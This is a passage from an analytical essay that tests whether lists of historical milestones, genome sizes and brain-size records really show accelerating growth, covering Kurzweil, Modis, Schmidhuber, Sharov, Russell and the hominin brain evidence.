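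His explanation is a random walk in which the number of lineages keeps growing. In the example above, the highest of 1,024 lineages would reach about level 21 after 40 steps, so quadrupling the number of steps only roughly doubles the maximum. But if the walk began with one lineage and every lineage split in two at each step, the highest would be close to level 41. The maximum would climb steadily, and if each level stood for a fixed percentage increase in brain size, the largest brain size would grow exponentially. Mussini notes that the largest brain sizes relative to body size rose roughly exponentially, faster than a plain random walk predicts.

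The argument depends on the number of species having grown exponentially too, which palaeontologists dispute. Some find that diversity followed a logistic curve and levelled off, and they attribute the apparent exponential growth to the better fossil record of recent periods. Mussini relies on simulations from 2022 in which regional diversity mostly grew exponentially, with interruptions such as mass extinctions. He accepts that if diversity had reached a ceiling, the recent cluster of intelligent animals would need a special explanation.

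Mussini's claim about humans is weaker than his claim about animals. Of the eight groups, only the apes produced a species with open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the techniques of the last. Mussini argues that this step was not hard, since it took less than 10 million years after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But once a hard step has succeeded, the time it took is weak evidence of how difficult it was.

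Mussini has a better argument based on how much time remains. Social, tool-using animals have existed for about 100 million years and could last for a total of roughly 1,300 million. If human culture were a single hard step, it would be equally likely to occur at any point in that period, so it would have about an 8% chance of occurring in the first 100 million years. If such animals have only 500 million years left, the chance rises to 17%. These low probabilities moderately support his view, but the other seven groups have not taken the same step, which counts against it.

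### What a forecaster could still infer

Even if the trend is passive, maximum intelligence could still rise, provided that lineages keep varying and no upper limit is close. New records should become less frequent if the number of lineages stays constant, but could keep coming at a steady rate if it grows exponentially. Mussini therefore expects other species with human-like intelligence to evolve, perhaps within 10 to 100 million years. A mass extinction could upset this forecast by removing many lineages, including the most intelligent.

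If this view is right, a forecaster could not expect any particular lineage to keep growing more intelligent. An intelligent species would be as likely to have less intelligent descendants as more intelligent ones, and the next species to set a record for intelligence might come from a different branch. The past rise of the human lineage would be especially poor evidence that the rise will continue, because a lineage that stayed simple could not have produced observers.

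The argument against a general tendency toward intelligence applies to biological lineages but not to computers. Engineers deliberately keep changes that improve performance, so computers can have a general tendency to improve even if animal intelligence did not.

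## Whether lists of milestones measure anything

Kurzweil's straight line, Modis's hump and Korotayev's hyperbola are all based on lists of great events. The shrinking gaps between those events may reflect the pace of change on Earth or how people remember the past.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this doubt about a list of his own in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He measured the time before 2040 in 80-year lifetimes and found a turning point each time the number of lifetimes halved. Modern humans spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040. The bow and arrow came at 256 lifetimes, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64, and so on down to the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime, or the year 2000. The dates fit this pattern to within about 10%. Schmidhuber added that readers should be wary, because he was born in 1963, hoped to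 witness the convergence in 2040 and could hardly expect to live long past it.

Schmidhuber then asked whether such lists merely show how people allocate memory. People may give equal space, in memory and in history books, to ever longer stretches of the past, so that the period from four to eight lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period from two to four. Events would then seem to crowd toward the present whenever the list was made. A historian in 1525, for example, could have listed Western printing (about 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge around 1540. He offered this as speculation and did not test it on old chronicles.

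### A curve without any acceleration

Memory alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that equally important events happened once a year for the last 1,024 years, but a chronicler remembers only those from 1,024, 512 and 256 years ago, and so on down to last year. Each gap between remembered events would be half as long as the one before, even though the events happened at a constant rate.

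| Age of the remembered event (years) | Years until the next remembered event | Apparent events per year | Actual events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 512 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 256 | 128 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 64 | 32 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An event of age a is followed by one of age a/2, so the gap between them is a/2. Korotayev's rate is one divided by the gap:

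rate = 1 / (a/2) = 2/a

Taking logarithms gives log(rate) = log 2 − log(a), which is a straight line on log-log axes. The apparent pace rises 512-fold, although the real pace stays constant.

If each event is r times as old as the next, the same steps give:

rate = [r / (r − 1)] / a

Korotayev found a constant of 2.054 for Modis's milestones. This means only that each milestone is about 1.95 times as old as the next (r = 2.054/1.054), with ages counted back from 2029. In the actual list, the ratios range from 1.5 to 4.0, with a median of 2.0.

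The ratio depends in turn on how many milestones are on the list. If 10 milestones are spaced in equal ratios from 4 billion years ago to 1991, the constant is about 1.1. With 20 milestones it is 1.6, and with 40 it is 2.6. Two people who each pick a couple of dozen milestones from the same span will therefore get similar constants, even if their lists share no events.

The chronicler's curve becomes infinite at the moment of writing, whereas Korotayev's curves become infinite more than 20 years after Modis and Panov compiled their lists. Memory could explain that delay too. Schmidhuber (2007) remarks in the paper *2006* that the long-term significance of an event is harder to judge the more recent it is. Compilers may therefore leave out recent events, which lengthens the last gaps and pushes the date when the fitted curve becomes infinite into the future. For instance, Modis's list has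 no milestone between 1950 and 1995, though it would have one in 1975 if each milestone were half as old as the one before.

None of this proves that change was steady. A real hyperbolic acceleration would also produce milestones whose ages shrink by a constant factor, so we cannot tell from the graph alone whether the pattern comes from real acceleration or selective memory.

### Extending the line to the present

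In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" graph stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that, if the trend had held, major inventions would by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, but considered this graph a cheat.

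Kurzweil replied by email that it is not valid to extend a straight line on double-logarithmic axes. An axis that shows the logarithm of years before the present cannot show future dates. He would extend a line only if time is on a linear axis and the other quantity is on a logarithmic one, and only after checking that the trend will not soon reach a limit. He wrote that the milestone graph simply shows that change accelerated in the past.

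Kurzweil is right about Drum's extension, because its absurd result comes from counting back from the present day. Korotayev's formula, which counts back from 2029, gives a gap of about 12 years in 2005. But Kurzweil's reply also means that his graph is not a countdown. The milestones do not form a straight line on the axes he accepts for forecasting, so his forecasts have to rest on other data, mainly about computing.

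The graph alone isn't enough to show even that change accelerated in the past. The next event on a list must already have happened, so the gap after an event can't be longer than the time since that event. For example, an event from 50 years ago can't be followed by a gap of a thousand years. The recent end of the line must therefore be low, whatever the real pace of change.

### Whether the singularity is always near

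Kevin Kelly took Drum's point further in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium), arguing that the curve always seems to become infinite "just about now". If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the graph in 1800, the curve would have seemed to become infinite around 1800. Kelly added that an exponential curve on linear axes looks almost vertical wherever the plot ends.

He mistakes the straight line for exponential growth. His Franklin example also works only if Franklin draws up his own list. Modis's list puts the Renaissance 339 years before 1800. A curve converging on 1800 would need the next milestone about 170 years after the Renaissance, but the industrial revolution came 314 years after it. A chronicler in 1800 would presumably have included other events that seemed important then, as in Schmidhuber's example from 1525.

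Old chronologies could therefore test the memory explanation. If the pace of change really follows a hyperbola that ends around 2029, curves fitted to lists written in 1600, 1700 and 1800 should all end around then. If memory produces the curve, each should end soon after its list was written.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answers that his singularity is like the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past, and not an infinity. He accepts that exponential growth looks the same at every point on the curve, but argues that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, another three doublings took it from 10 million to 80 million, with far greater consequences.

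This reply refutes Kelly's mathematical objection. A commenter on a later repost of Kelly's essay made the related point that a phase transition can change the rules abruptly even while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. But if the singularity depends on technology reaching a level that transforms society, its date depends on what that level is, and a list of milestones contains no information about that.

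### Connecting chosen dots

In *Postscript Re* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted to find. A pessimist could do the same with space exploration by listing Sputnik and the Apollo programme, then the space shuttle, then failed missions to Mars, and find a trend toward no space exploration. Lanier also imagined a dinosaur forecaster who noticed that animals were getting bigger and predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon.

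Lanier's best example comes from his childhood in the 1960s, when social change seemed to be accelerating toward a singularity around 1969. He lists American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle and several later movements. If the first three are dated to 1776, 1861 and 1920, they fall 193, 108 and 49 years before 1969, so each is about twice as far from that year as the next. Lanier thinks such trends are real but run into limits or give way to other processes.

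Kurzweil's main answer to the charge that he selected milestones to fit his trend is that other people's lists show the same trend. The first chapter of his book, available as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), combines fifteen of these lists. Kurzweil (2006) stressed that the compilers were not trying to prove or disprove his point, and that most did not discuss acceleration. Kurzweil (2007) added that disagreements about dates are too small to matter, since nobody thinks that the Internet took a million years to develop or that the Cambrian explosion took ten years.

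That last argument has some force, because it concerns how long changes took rather than which ones people remember. But the comparison was almost bound to show recent changes as faster than ancient ones, because nothing that began in the last century could have taken a million years, and geologists cannot date events of 500 million years ago to within a decade.

### How independent the fifteen lists are

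The fifteen lists make it unlikely that Kurzweil produced the line by picking his own points. They are weaker evidence against Schmidhuber's point that their compilers, all contemporaries, may share a bias.

The lists are also not fully independent of each other. Two are by Modis, who writes that the other lists influenced his own to some extent. Two more come from the proceedings of a single symposium in 1991. Modis also assigned the exact dates to the events listed by Carl Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History and Paul Boyer.

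In another list, Richard Coren measures the ages of the last two milestones, printing and digital computing, from 2140. That makes printing 3.6 times as old as digital computing, which fits the ratios of between 3.6 and 7 in the rest of the list. Measured from 2000, printing would be 10 times as old.

Several of the lists show little or no acceleration over long stretches. The dates in Modis's appendix make this easy to check:

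- Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which each second covers about 475 years. From the first Egyptian dynasties onward, his list has an entry every 400 to 500 years, or about one per second.
- The list from the 1991 symposium has one entry every 100 million years between 600 million and 100 million years ago.
- A list of 14 human ancestors and relatives, adapted from the book *From Lucy to Language*, covers the period from 4.4 million to 100,000 years ago. The first six gaps average 333,000 years and the last seven 329,000.

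Plotted on one graph, such lists still form a falling line. The symposium divided 4.6 billion years into 18 entries, while the list of human relatives divides about 4 million years into 14. The gaps are shorter in the second list mainly because it covers a shorter period. A few lists, such as the museum's, cover nearly the whole span and do have shrinking gaps, but a compiler who covers the whole span is also the most likely to give recent times extra space. In Sagan's list, the layout fixed how much space each period received, and the spacing of his events followed it. Modis noticed this too, but treated it as a distortion peculiar to Sagan's calendar.

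Modis's method of combining the lists probably strengthened the pattern. He sorted 302 dates into intervals that widen logarithmically into the past, choosing the widths so that each contained one cluster of events. He took the peaks of the clusters as his canonical milestones. Intervals that widen in proportion to age tend to produce milestones spaced in proportion to age, which is the regularity Korotayev later found.

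### Panov's list as the hardest case

Panov's list, which shares no sources with Modis's, is the best evidence for a real pattern. Korotayev (2025) republished the comparison of the two lists in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. The comparison is good evidence that neither man adjusted his list to match the other's, but people who use different sources can still share habits of dividing up the past.

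Panov's descriptions suggest that the units he uses to divide history get shorter toward the present, partly because scholars divide the recent past more finely. His early revolutions mark the beginnings of the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras. The next two mark the beginnings of the Neogene and Quaternary, which are periods, the smaller units within an era. He does not list the Jurassic or the Cretaceous, which are earlier periods. After the Quaternary come stone-tool cultures, and then the ancient world, the Middle Ages and the modern age.

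His constant, 1.886, is no surprise either, since his 20 milestones cover almost the same span as 26 of Modis's 27. The remaining finding is that both authors spaced their milestones in roughly constant ratios over four billion years. Either a real acceleration or Schmidhuber's rule of memory would produce that pattern.

### Why a close fit does not help

We cannot use Korotayev's R² of 0.999 to decide between the two explanations. If each milestone is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next, as on Modis's list, the gap after it is between a third and three-quarters of its age. That variation is tiny compared with the range of the rates, so such a list will have an R² of about 0.99 or higher, however irregular the ratios are. The chronicler's list has an R² of exactly 1 even though nothing accelerated in that case.

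A high R² also does not show how the events were chosen for the list, and adding more lists made the same way would not help.

### A series that could pass the test

A better series would use a rule set before anyone looks at the dates, so that nobody could add or leave out milestones to suit a trend. For instance, researchers could record when the heaviest brain on Earth first exceeded 1 gram, 2 grams, 4 grams and so on. The gaps between these dates would show whether growth was speeding up.

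The rule would have to treat every period the same way, while allowing for the fact that less of the older evidence survives. It would also have to determine what counts as the newest entry, whereas Modis used his own judgement in 2025 when he ranked AI alongside the Internet. With such a rule, researchers could fit a curve to the older part of the series and test whether it predicts the rest, which it could fail to do.

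Kurzweil's chart of communication technologies is partly a measurement. It compares how long inventions such as the telephone and television took to reach mass use, which he defines as a quarter of the population in advanced countries. The threshold is fixed, but he chose the technologies, and they are all recent.

World product comes closer to a measurement, because its doublings do not depend on anyone's choice of events. The early estimates are poor, but the difference between Hanson's farming and industrial modes is so large that economic growth almost certainly sped up. That record does not cover the billions of years before humans, for which the best measurements are the sizes of genomes and brains.

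## Whether genomes and brains show a smooth rise

In *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), Carl Sagan estimated how many bits of information organisms carry in their genes and in their brains, and plotted both on one graph against the date when each kind of organism first appeared. For most of the history of life, genes held more. Sagan thought this changed in the Carboniferous period, roughly 300 to 360 million years ago, when an early reptile became the first animal with more information in its brain than in its genes.

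Information is easier to count in genes than in brains, because DNA has four kinds of base and so each base pair carries two bits. On this basis, University of Texas' *The Origin of Intelligence*, a lecture that draws on Sagan's book, gives a bacterium about a million bits, an amoeba 500 million and a human 6 billion. Sagan's figure for humans was 20 billion, but biblio-excerptise's *The Dragons of Eden*, a set of reading notes, objects that the 5 billion nucleotides he assumed would carry only 10 billion bits.

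The brain's storage capacity is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many bits a neuron stores. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between them. At one bit per synapse, it holds about 17,000 times as much as the genome, but at one bit per neuron it holds only 17 times as much. The estimated date when brains overtook genes depends heavily on which assumption is used. Sagan's graph is good evidence that brains became a second large store of information, but it provides little evidence of how fast either store grew.

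### A doubling time for genomes

Total DNA is a poor measure of complexity, because much of it consists of repeats and of stretches with no known function. Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, therefore counted only functional DNA and counted duplicated sequences once. He estimated this quantity for five groups and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

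log₁₀(y) = 8.64 + 0.89x

Here y is the number of functional base pairs and x is time in billions of years, with the present at zero and the past negative. The table compares his estimates with the line. The last column gives the doubling time between each group and the one before it.

| Group | First appeared (years ago) | Functional base pairs | Value on the line | Doubling time since the previous group |
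|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cells | 3.5 billion | 0.5 million | 0.3 million | |
| Complex cells | about 2 billion | 2.9 million | 7 million | 590 million years |
| Worms | 1 billion | 73 million | 56 million | 215 million years |
| Fish | 500 million | 133 million | 157 million | 570 million years |
| Mammals | 125 million | 480 million | 340 million | 200 million years |

The line has an R² of 0.97, yet the doubling time between neighbouring points varies almost threefold. As with the milestone curves, a wide range on the vertical axis makes an uneven series look regular. With only five points, we cannot tell whether the unevenness is real or comes from errors in the estimates.

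In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) used the same line to date the origin of life. They estimated a doubling time of 376 million years and extended the line back to a single base pair 9.7 billion years ago, more than 5 billion years before Earth formed. They concluded that life began elsewhere and reached Earth as microbes, an idea known as panspermia.

Their figures are inconsistent. At 376 million years per doubling, a genome that started with one base pair would double about 26 times in 9.7 billion years and reach about 60 million base pairs. But the mammals in the data have 480 million, which would take 10.8 billion years. Sharov's equation implies a doubling time of 338 million years, which fits both the origin date and the mammal value, so the figure of 376 million is probably a mistake. The discrepancy matters little because, when Sharov varied the two oldest points within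 their margins of error, the doubling time ranged from about 250 to 450 million years and the origin from 7 to 13 billion years ago.

The mammal value has held up fairly well. Sharov assumed that 15% of the genome is functional. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) estimated in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* that natural selection protects that share of the genome from change. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, which compares 240 species, gives about 13%. Even the lower figure would move the origin date by less than half a billion years.

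### Which lineages the line follows

Sharov deliberately traced the groups whose genomes had grown the most. He left out plants, partly because their functional genomes grew more slowly than those of vertebrates. For the two oldest points, he used the smallest genomes of living simple and complex cells. These came mostly from parasites, which may have lost genes that their ancestors had. He chose them because a smaller starting genome makes the line steeper and the origin of life more recent, which works against his own conclusion. But the line then begins with the smallest genomes in a group and ends with some of the largest, so part of the rise comes from how he chose the genomes.

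Sharov and Gordon calculated slower growth for the two groups of simple cells on their own. Measured from the smallest known genomes to the largest, the doubling time was 756 million years for bacteria and 1,080 million for archaea. They took this as a sign that growth sped up when complex cells appeared, which would make life even older.

The biologist Eugene Koonin, who reviewed Sharov's paper, concluded the opposite. He wrote that, as far as anyone knows, simple cells reached their typical complexity very early and then stayed there for billions of years. In his view, Sharov had drawn a single line through an early burst, a long standstill and another burst that produced complex cells.

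Later work supports Koonin. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* dates the most recent ancestor of all living things to about 4.2 billion years ago and estimates that its genome had at least 2.5 million base pairs. Sharov's line gives about 80,000 for that date, roughly a thirtieth as many. If the estimate is right, the largest known bacterial genome, with 13 million base pairs, is only about five times as large as the ancestor's, which is an average of one doubling every 1.8 billion years.

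A straight line through that ancestor and mammals, extended backward, would reach a single base pair about 15.6 billion years ago, before the Big Bang. So growth must have been faster at the start than later, wherever life began.

Reconstructions of this ancestor are uncertain. In *A consensus view of the proteome of the last universal common ancestor*, Crapitto, Campbell and colleagues (2022) compared eight of them and found that no two agreed even moderately on its genes. But even a genome much smaller than 2.5 million base pairs would be far above the line. Arcady Mushegian, another reviewer of Sharov's paper, cited reconstructions with 600 to 1,000 genes. At about 1,000 base pairs per gene, the smallest of those would have about 600,000 base pairs, more than seven times the line's value.

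### The defence of a steady rate

Sharov and Gordon's case for exponential growth rests on three feedbacks:

- Genes help each other. A gene that makes DNA copying more accurate protects every other gene, including ones that evolve later.
- New genes usually start out as copies of old ones, so a large genome has more raw material.
- A more complex body has more kinds of cells, which gives new genes more roles to fill.

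These are good reasons to expect larger genomes to grow faster, but they do not explain why the percentage rate should stay the same for billions of years. Sharov and Gordon defend a constant rate by arguing that sudden changes in the fossil record mostly concern body shape and the spread of existing species, while complexity can keep growing unseen at the molecular level. They also think evolution was slower at first because early life lacked accurate copying and a supply of ready-made molecules.

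That last argument assumes that life started with the equivalent of one base pair. Chris Adami, the third reviewer, objected that the first organisms must have had a genome of some minimum size, and that this size determines the date. Sharov's line passes 100,000 base pairs about 4.1 billion years ago, when Earth already existed, so more than half of its 9.7 billion years covers earlier stages for which there is no evidence. Adami compared the method to using four of his own marathon times to predict when he would break the world record.

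Sharov replied that he was offering supporting evidence rather than proof. As a test, he suggested that if panspermia is right, bacteria with the same genetic machinery as ours might be found elsewhere in the solar system. Unless such bacteria are found, the early date is better taken as a sign that the line does not extend that far back.

In *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, Juckett (2026) extends the method to other measures, including the number of genes, the volume of a cell and the energy needed to build one. He traces seven trends back to very simple starting points, such as a DNA strand of 100 bases. The resulting dates are fairly close together, ranging from about 7 to 10.5 billion years ago, with an average of 8.6 billion.

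That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The measures use many of the same organisms and dates, and the trend for the energy needed to build a cell has only four points. For gene number and for the sites where proteins bind to each other, Juckett plotted one measure against another and then added a time scale to the plot. The trend in gene number also has a clear break. In simple cells, a genome ten times as long has about nine times as many genes, but in complex organisms it has only about twice as many. Juckett restores the straight line by adding the logarithm of the number of cell types. He acknowledges that he assumes steady growth from early chemistry to the present. This assumption largely determines the date.

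Sharov and Gordon also do not believe that complexity has grown at a single rate up to the present. They estimate that the complexity of human functions, including language, books and computers, now doubles about every 20 years, so by their account the growth of complexity has sped up more than ten-millionfold.

### Brain size corrected for body size

Larger animals generally have larger brains, partly because a larger body needs more nerve cells to run it. The psychologist Harry Jerison proposed a correction in 1973. In his formula, the expected brain mass of a mammal, in grams, is:

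expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3)

An animal's encephalization quotient, or EQ, is its actual brain mass divided by this expected mass. For a 65-kilogram person, the formula gives 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 grams, so a person of that weight with a 1,350-gram brain has an EQ of about 7. A five-tonne elephant has an expected brain mass of 3.5 kilograms and an actual one of about 4.6, so its EQ is only 1.3.

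The formula's weak point is its fixed power of 2/3. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, analysed 1,504 mammals and found that no single power fits them all. Even on logarithmic axes, the relationship between brain and body size is a curve that flattens as animals get larger. Brain size increases about 44% less with body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. A fixed power therefore makes very large mammals look less encephalized than they are. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* reports that birds follow a similar curve.

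The correction also assumes that only the "extra" part of the brain matters for intelligence. If the total number of neurons matters too, a small animal with a high EQ may have less mental capacity than a large one with a low EQ.

### Russell's series of record holders

In 1981 the palaeontologist Dale Russell tried to trace the highest encephalization on Earth through time. His list started with insects and worms, whose level he set at 1, and went through early fish, mammal-like reptiles, early mammals, a dinosaur and fossil primates to *Homo sapiens*, at 354. Hanson used later brain data from Russell for his stage before hunting.

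Russell found a break in the trend about 230 million years ago, when growth slowed. If the earlier pace had continued, some animal would have reached the human level 60 million years ago. At the later pace, the rise from worm to human level would have taken 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. He concluded that human intelligence would not exist without the faster early growth.

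This is evidence against one smooth curve, but the break is doubtful. The trend before it rests on three entries, and the earlier entries are mainly sea animals, while the later ones lived on land. Russell suggested that the break occurred because land plants had begun to hold back nutrients that once reached the sea. The switch from one set of animals to another could also have produced it, especially as the brains of worms and fish are hard to compare on one scale. Russell called the available information imprecise and incomplete.

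He plotted the series on double-logarithmic axes, so a straight stretch does not mean a constant doubling time. The last part of the series shows this. That part starts from the level of an average living mammal, which he dated to about 35 million years ago.

| Period | Rise in encephalization | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Average living mammal to *Australopithecus*, 35 to 5 million years ago | 40 to 136 | 17 million years |
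| *Australopithecus* to *Homo habilis*, 5 to 2.3 million years ago | 136 to 177 | 7 million years |
| *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, 2.3 to 1.5 million years ago | 177 to 245 | 1.7 million years |
| *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, 1.5 to 0.25 million years ago | 245 to 354 | 2.4 million years |

Russell also projected the trend forward by adding 900,000 years to the age of every entry and extending the new line. In this projection, the human brain would be about three times its present size. He thought this physiologically possible, although such a brain could use nearly a third of an adult's daily energy. But as with Drum's extension of Kurzweil's graph, the result depends on how close to the end date one reads the line.

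### What neuron counts change

Brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. To count them, researchers can dissolve brain tissue into a uniform suspension, stain the neurons' nuclei and count the nuclei in small samples. The table gives published counts for some hard cases. The last column covers the cerebral cortex or, for the raven, the corresponding part of the forebrain.

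| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | | 37 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

The elephant ranks first in total neurons, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a human, though estimates for whales vary widely with the method. Humans rank first in EQ. The raven's brain weighs about 14 grams but has as many neurons in this part of the forebrain as the brain of a capuchin monkey, which weighs almost four times as much.

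The trend in brain size can differ in shape from the trend in neuron count. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 species and concluded that early mammals probably followed the same rule as today's rodents and some African mammals. As these animals' brains gain neurons, the neurons become larger and farther apart, so doubling the brain's size less than doubles the number of neurons. This mostly doesn't happen in primates, so they have many neurons for their brain size.

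Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, found that birds and mammals have far more neurons in the forebrain and cerebellum than reptiles do. The family tree suggests that the main differences come from as few as four major changes in the relation between brain size and neuron number over more than 300 million years. If so, neuron counts rose partly in steps that a graph of brain mass would not show. But the counts come from living animals, so they are better evidence of which branches changed than of how quickly each change happened.

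### A trend in three orders of mammals

The Marsh–Lartet rule, an old idea in palaeontology, is that mammals in general evolved larger brains relative to their bodies. Venditti and colleagues tested it by estimating how much relative brain size had changed along every branch of the mammal family tree. Species whose ancestors had changed a great deal should have relatively larger brains than other species if most of the change was upward, but not if increases and decreases were equally common.

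Across all mammals, more change went with larger brains. But when Venditti and colleagues looked at each order separately, they found a clear trend only in rodents, carnivores and, most strongly, primates. In bats, relative brain size changed about 2.5 times more slowly than the background rate for mammals.

Primates come closest to a sustained rise. Brain mass increased along more than 80% of the branches of their evolutionary tree, while body mass increased along fewer than 65%, so larger bodies cannot explain the trend. According to Venditti and colleagues, the trend lasted for over 55 million years. This is good evidence of a driven trend within one order.

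Even within primates, relative brain size did not evolve at a constant pace. On the branch that leads to humans, it evolved 23 times faster than the background rate. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* describes how some other primates evolved smaller brains.

### Growth among hominins

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Their skulls provide the most detailed record of brain growth in any lineage. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres, and *Homo sapiens* reached an average of 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age. That is slightly more than two doublings in seven million years.

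Researchers disagree about how steadily hominin brains grew. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) separated growth within each species from differences between species. They analysed 285 skulls, repeating the analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and family tree because dates, body weights and relationships were uncertain. After allowing for body mass, they found that brains grew over time within species, and that how recently a species lived had no clear effect of its own on brain size.

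This counts against the idea that brains grew in short bursts when new species appeared and otherwise stayed the same size. Brains grew faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues suggest that larger brains and culture, technology or language may have reinforced each other.

*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also favours accelerating growth over a random walk. Its best model adds a steady upward trend to the acceleration but fits only slightly better than acceleration alone.

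Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found a much less even pattern. He combined fourteen earlier datasets, grouped the skulls into periods of 100,000 years and identified four phases:

| Years ago | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | Little change |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | Growth |
| 1.5 million to 700,000 | Little change |
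| 700,000 to 10,000 | Growth |

Gingerich also compared every pair of dates within each dataset to see how the difference in brain size depended on the time between them. If brain size grows steadily, the difference should double when the interval doubles. In a random walk it should rise by only about 41%, and in a lineage that is not changing it should stay about the same. He could not distinguish one dataset of 110 skulls from a random walk, and others were closer to no change, even though brain size rises over the long run in all of them.

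The two results conflict less than they seem to. Püschel and colleagues measured brain size relative to body mass and followed separate species, while Gingerich measured brain volume along the broad lineage that led to modern humans. Brains could grow within each species while the overall average stays flat, if the mix of species in the record changes. But a smooth curve through all the skulls describes neither result well.

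Some small-brained hominins also survived until late in human evolution. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a brain volume of about 430 cubic centimetres for *Homo floresiensis*, which made sophisticated tools and lived on an Indonesian island between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa during the time of the Neanderthals, had a brain volume of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. The rising curve therefore shows growth in the largest hominin brains, which not every species shared.

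Several of Gingerich's datasets give a long-term growth rate of about 39 to 45% per million years on a logarithmic scale, or one doubling every 1.5 to 1.8 million years. At that rate, the human brain would grow by 42 to 50% in the next 900,000 years, far less than the tripling Russell projected.

### Sutskever's hominin slope

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used data on brain size in a talk about the future of AI at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. *Pre training Is Dead* reproduces a transcript of the talk. One slide plotted brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes. Most mammals lie near one line, while hominins lie along a steeper one. According to *an observation on self play*, a LessWrong post, the lesson for AI was that researchers may have found only the first of several scaling laws. A different way of building systems could then bring faster gains than more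 of the same training.

The chart does show that a lineage can leave the general pattern. If body mass doubles while brain mass triples, for example, the line has a slope of log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, compared with 2/3 in Jerison's formula. But the steeper line may not be a scaling law. Püschel and colleagues found no link between body mass and brain size within hominin species, so added body mass did not by itself produce larger brains. The line mainly shows that brains grew faster than bodies over time. This makes a different scaling rule for machines conceivable, but gives no reason to expect one at a particular time.

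### Whether human brains have recently shrunk

Many researchers think that the rise in human brain size has reversed. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss at about 10%, or 100 to 150 millilitres, over the last 10,000 years. *Cross-Modality Information Transfer* puts it at 13% over about 20,000 years. Bodies also became smaller, but according to *Shrunken Social Brains?* this explains only part of the loss.

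A loss of 10% would undo about 250,000 years of growth at the average hominin rate. The proposed explanations are speculative. One is that symbolic thinking let people process less raw information, so they needed less brain tissue. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* tested a mathematical model of brain growth that also produces a decrease. But the modeled decrease is only about 20 grams and begins around 180,000 years ago, much earlier than the skulls suggest.

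Others doubt that brains shrank at all. In 2021, the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decline to the last 3,000 years and linked it to complex societies, where people can rely on what others know. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski replied in 2022 that more than half of the nearly 1,000 skulls in that analysis came from the last century, leaving few from the period when the change supposedly occurred. They reanalysed the data and found no decline in the last 30,000 years. The uneven sample seriously weakens the case for a decline 3,000 years ago, but it matters less for older claims based on other collections.

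Human brain size stopped rising around the time farming, cities and writing began. People became able to achieve far more together while brain size stayed the same or fell, so for this period it is a poor proxy for the abilities of human societies.

### Where the rates change

The doubling times from these measures show how far the biological record is from a single exponential:

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
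|---|---|---|
| Largest bacterial genomes | Last 4.2 billion years | About 1.8 billion years |
| Functional DNA, from simple cells to mammals | 3.5 billion to 125 million years ago | About 340 million years |
| Average encephalization of mammals (Russell) | Last 45 million years | About 45 million years |
| Hominin brain volume | Roughly the last 3 million years, before any recent decline | 1.5 to 1.8 million years |
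| Human brain volume | Last 10,000 years | No growth |

The table joins different quantities and narrows at each step to a smaller group that includes humans, although its rows down to the hominins look like a long acceleration. A table that followed bacteria or bats instead would show slow growth or none.

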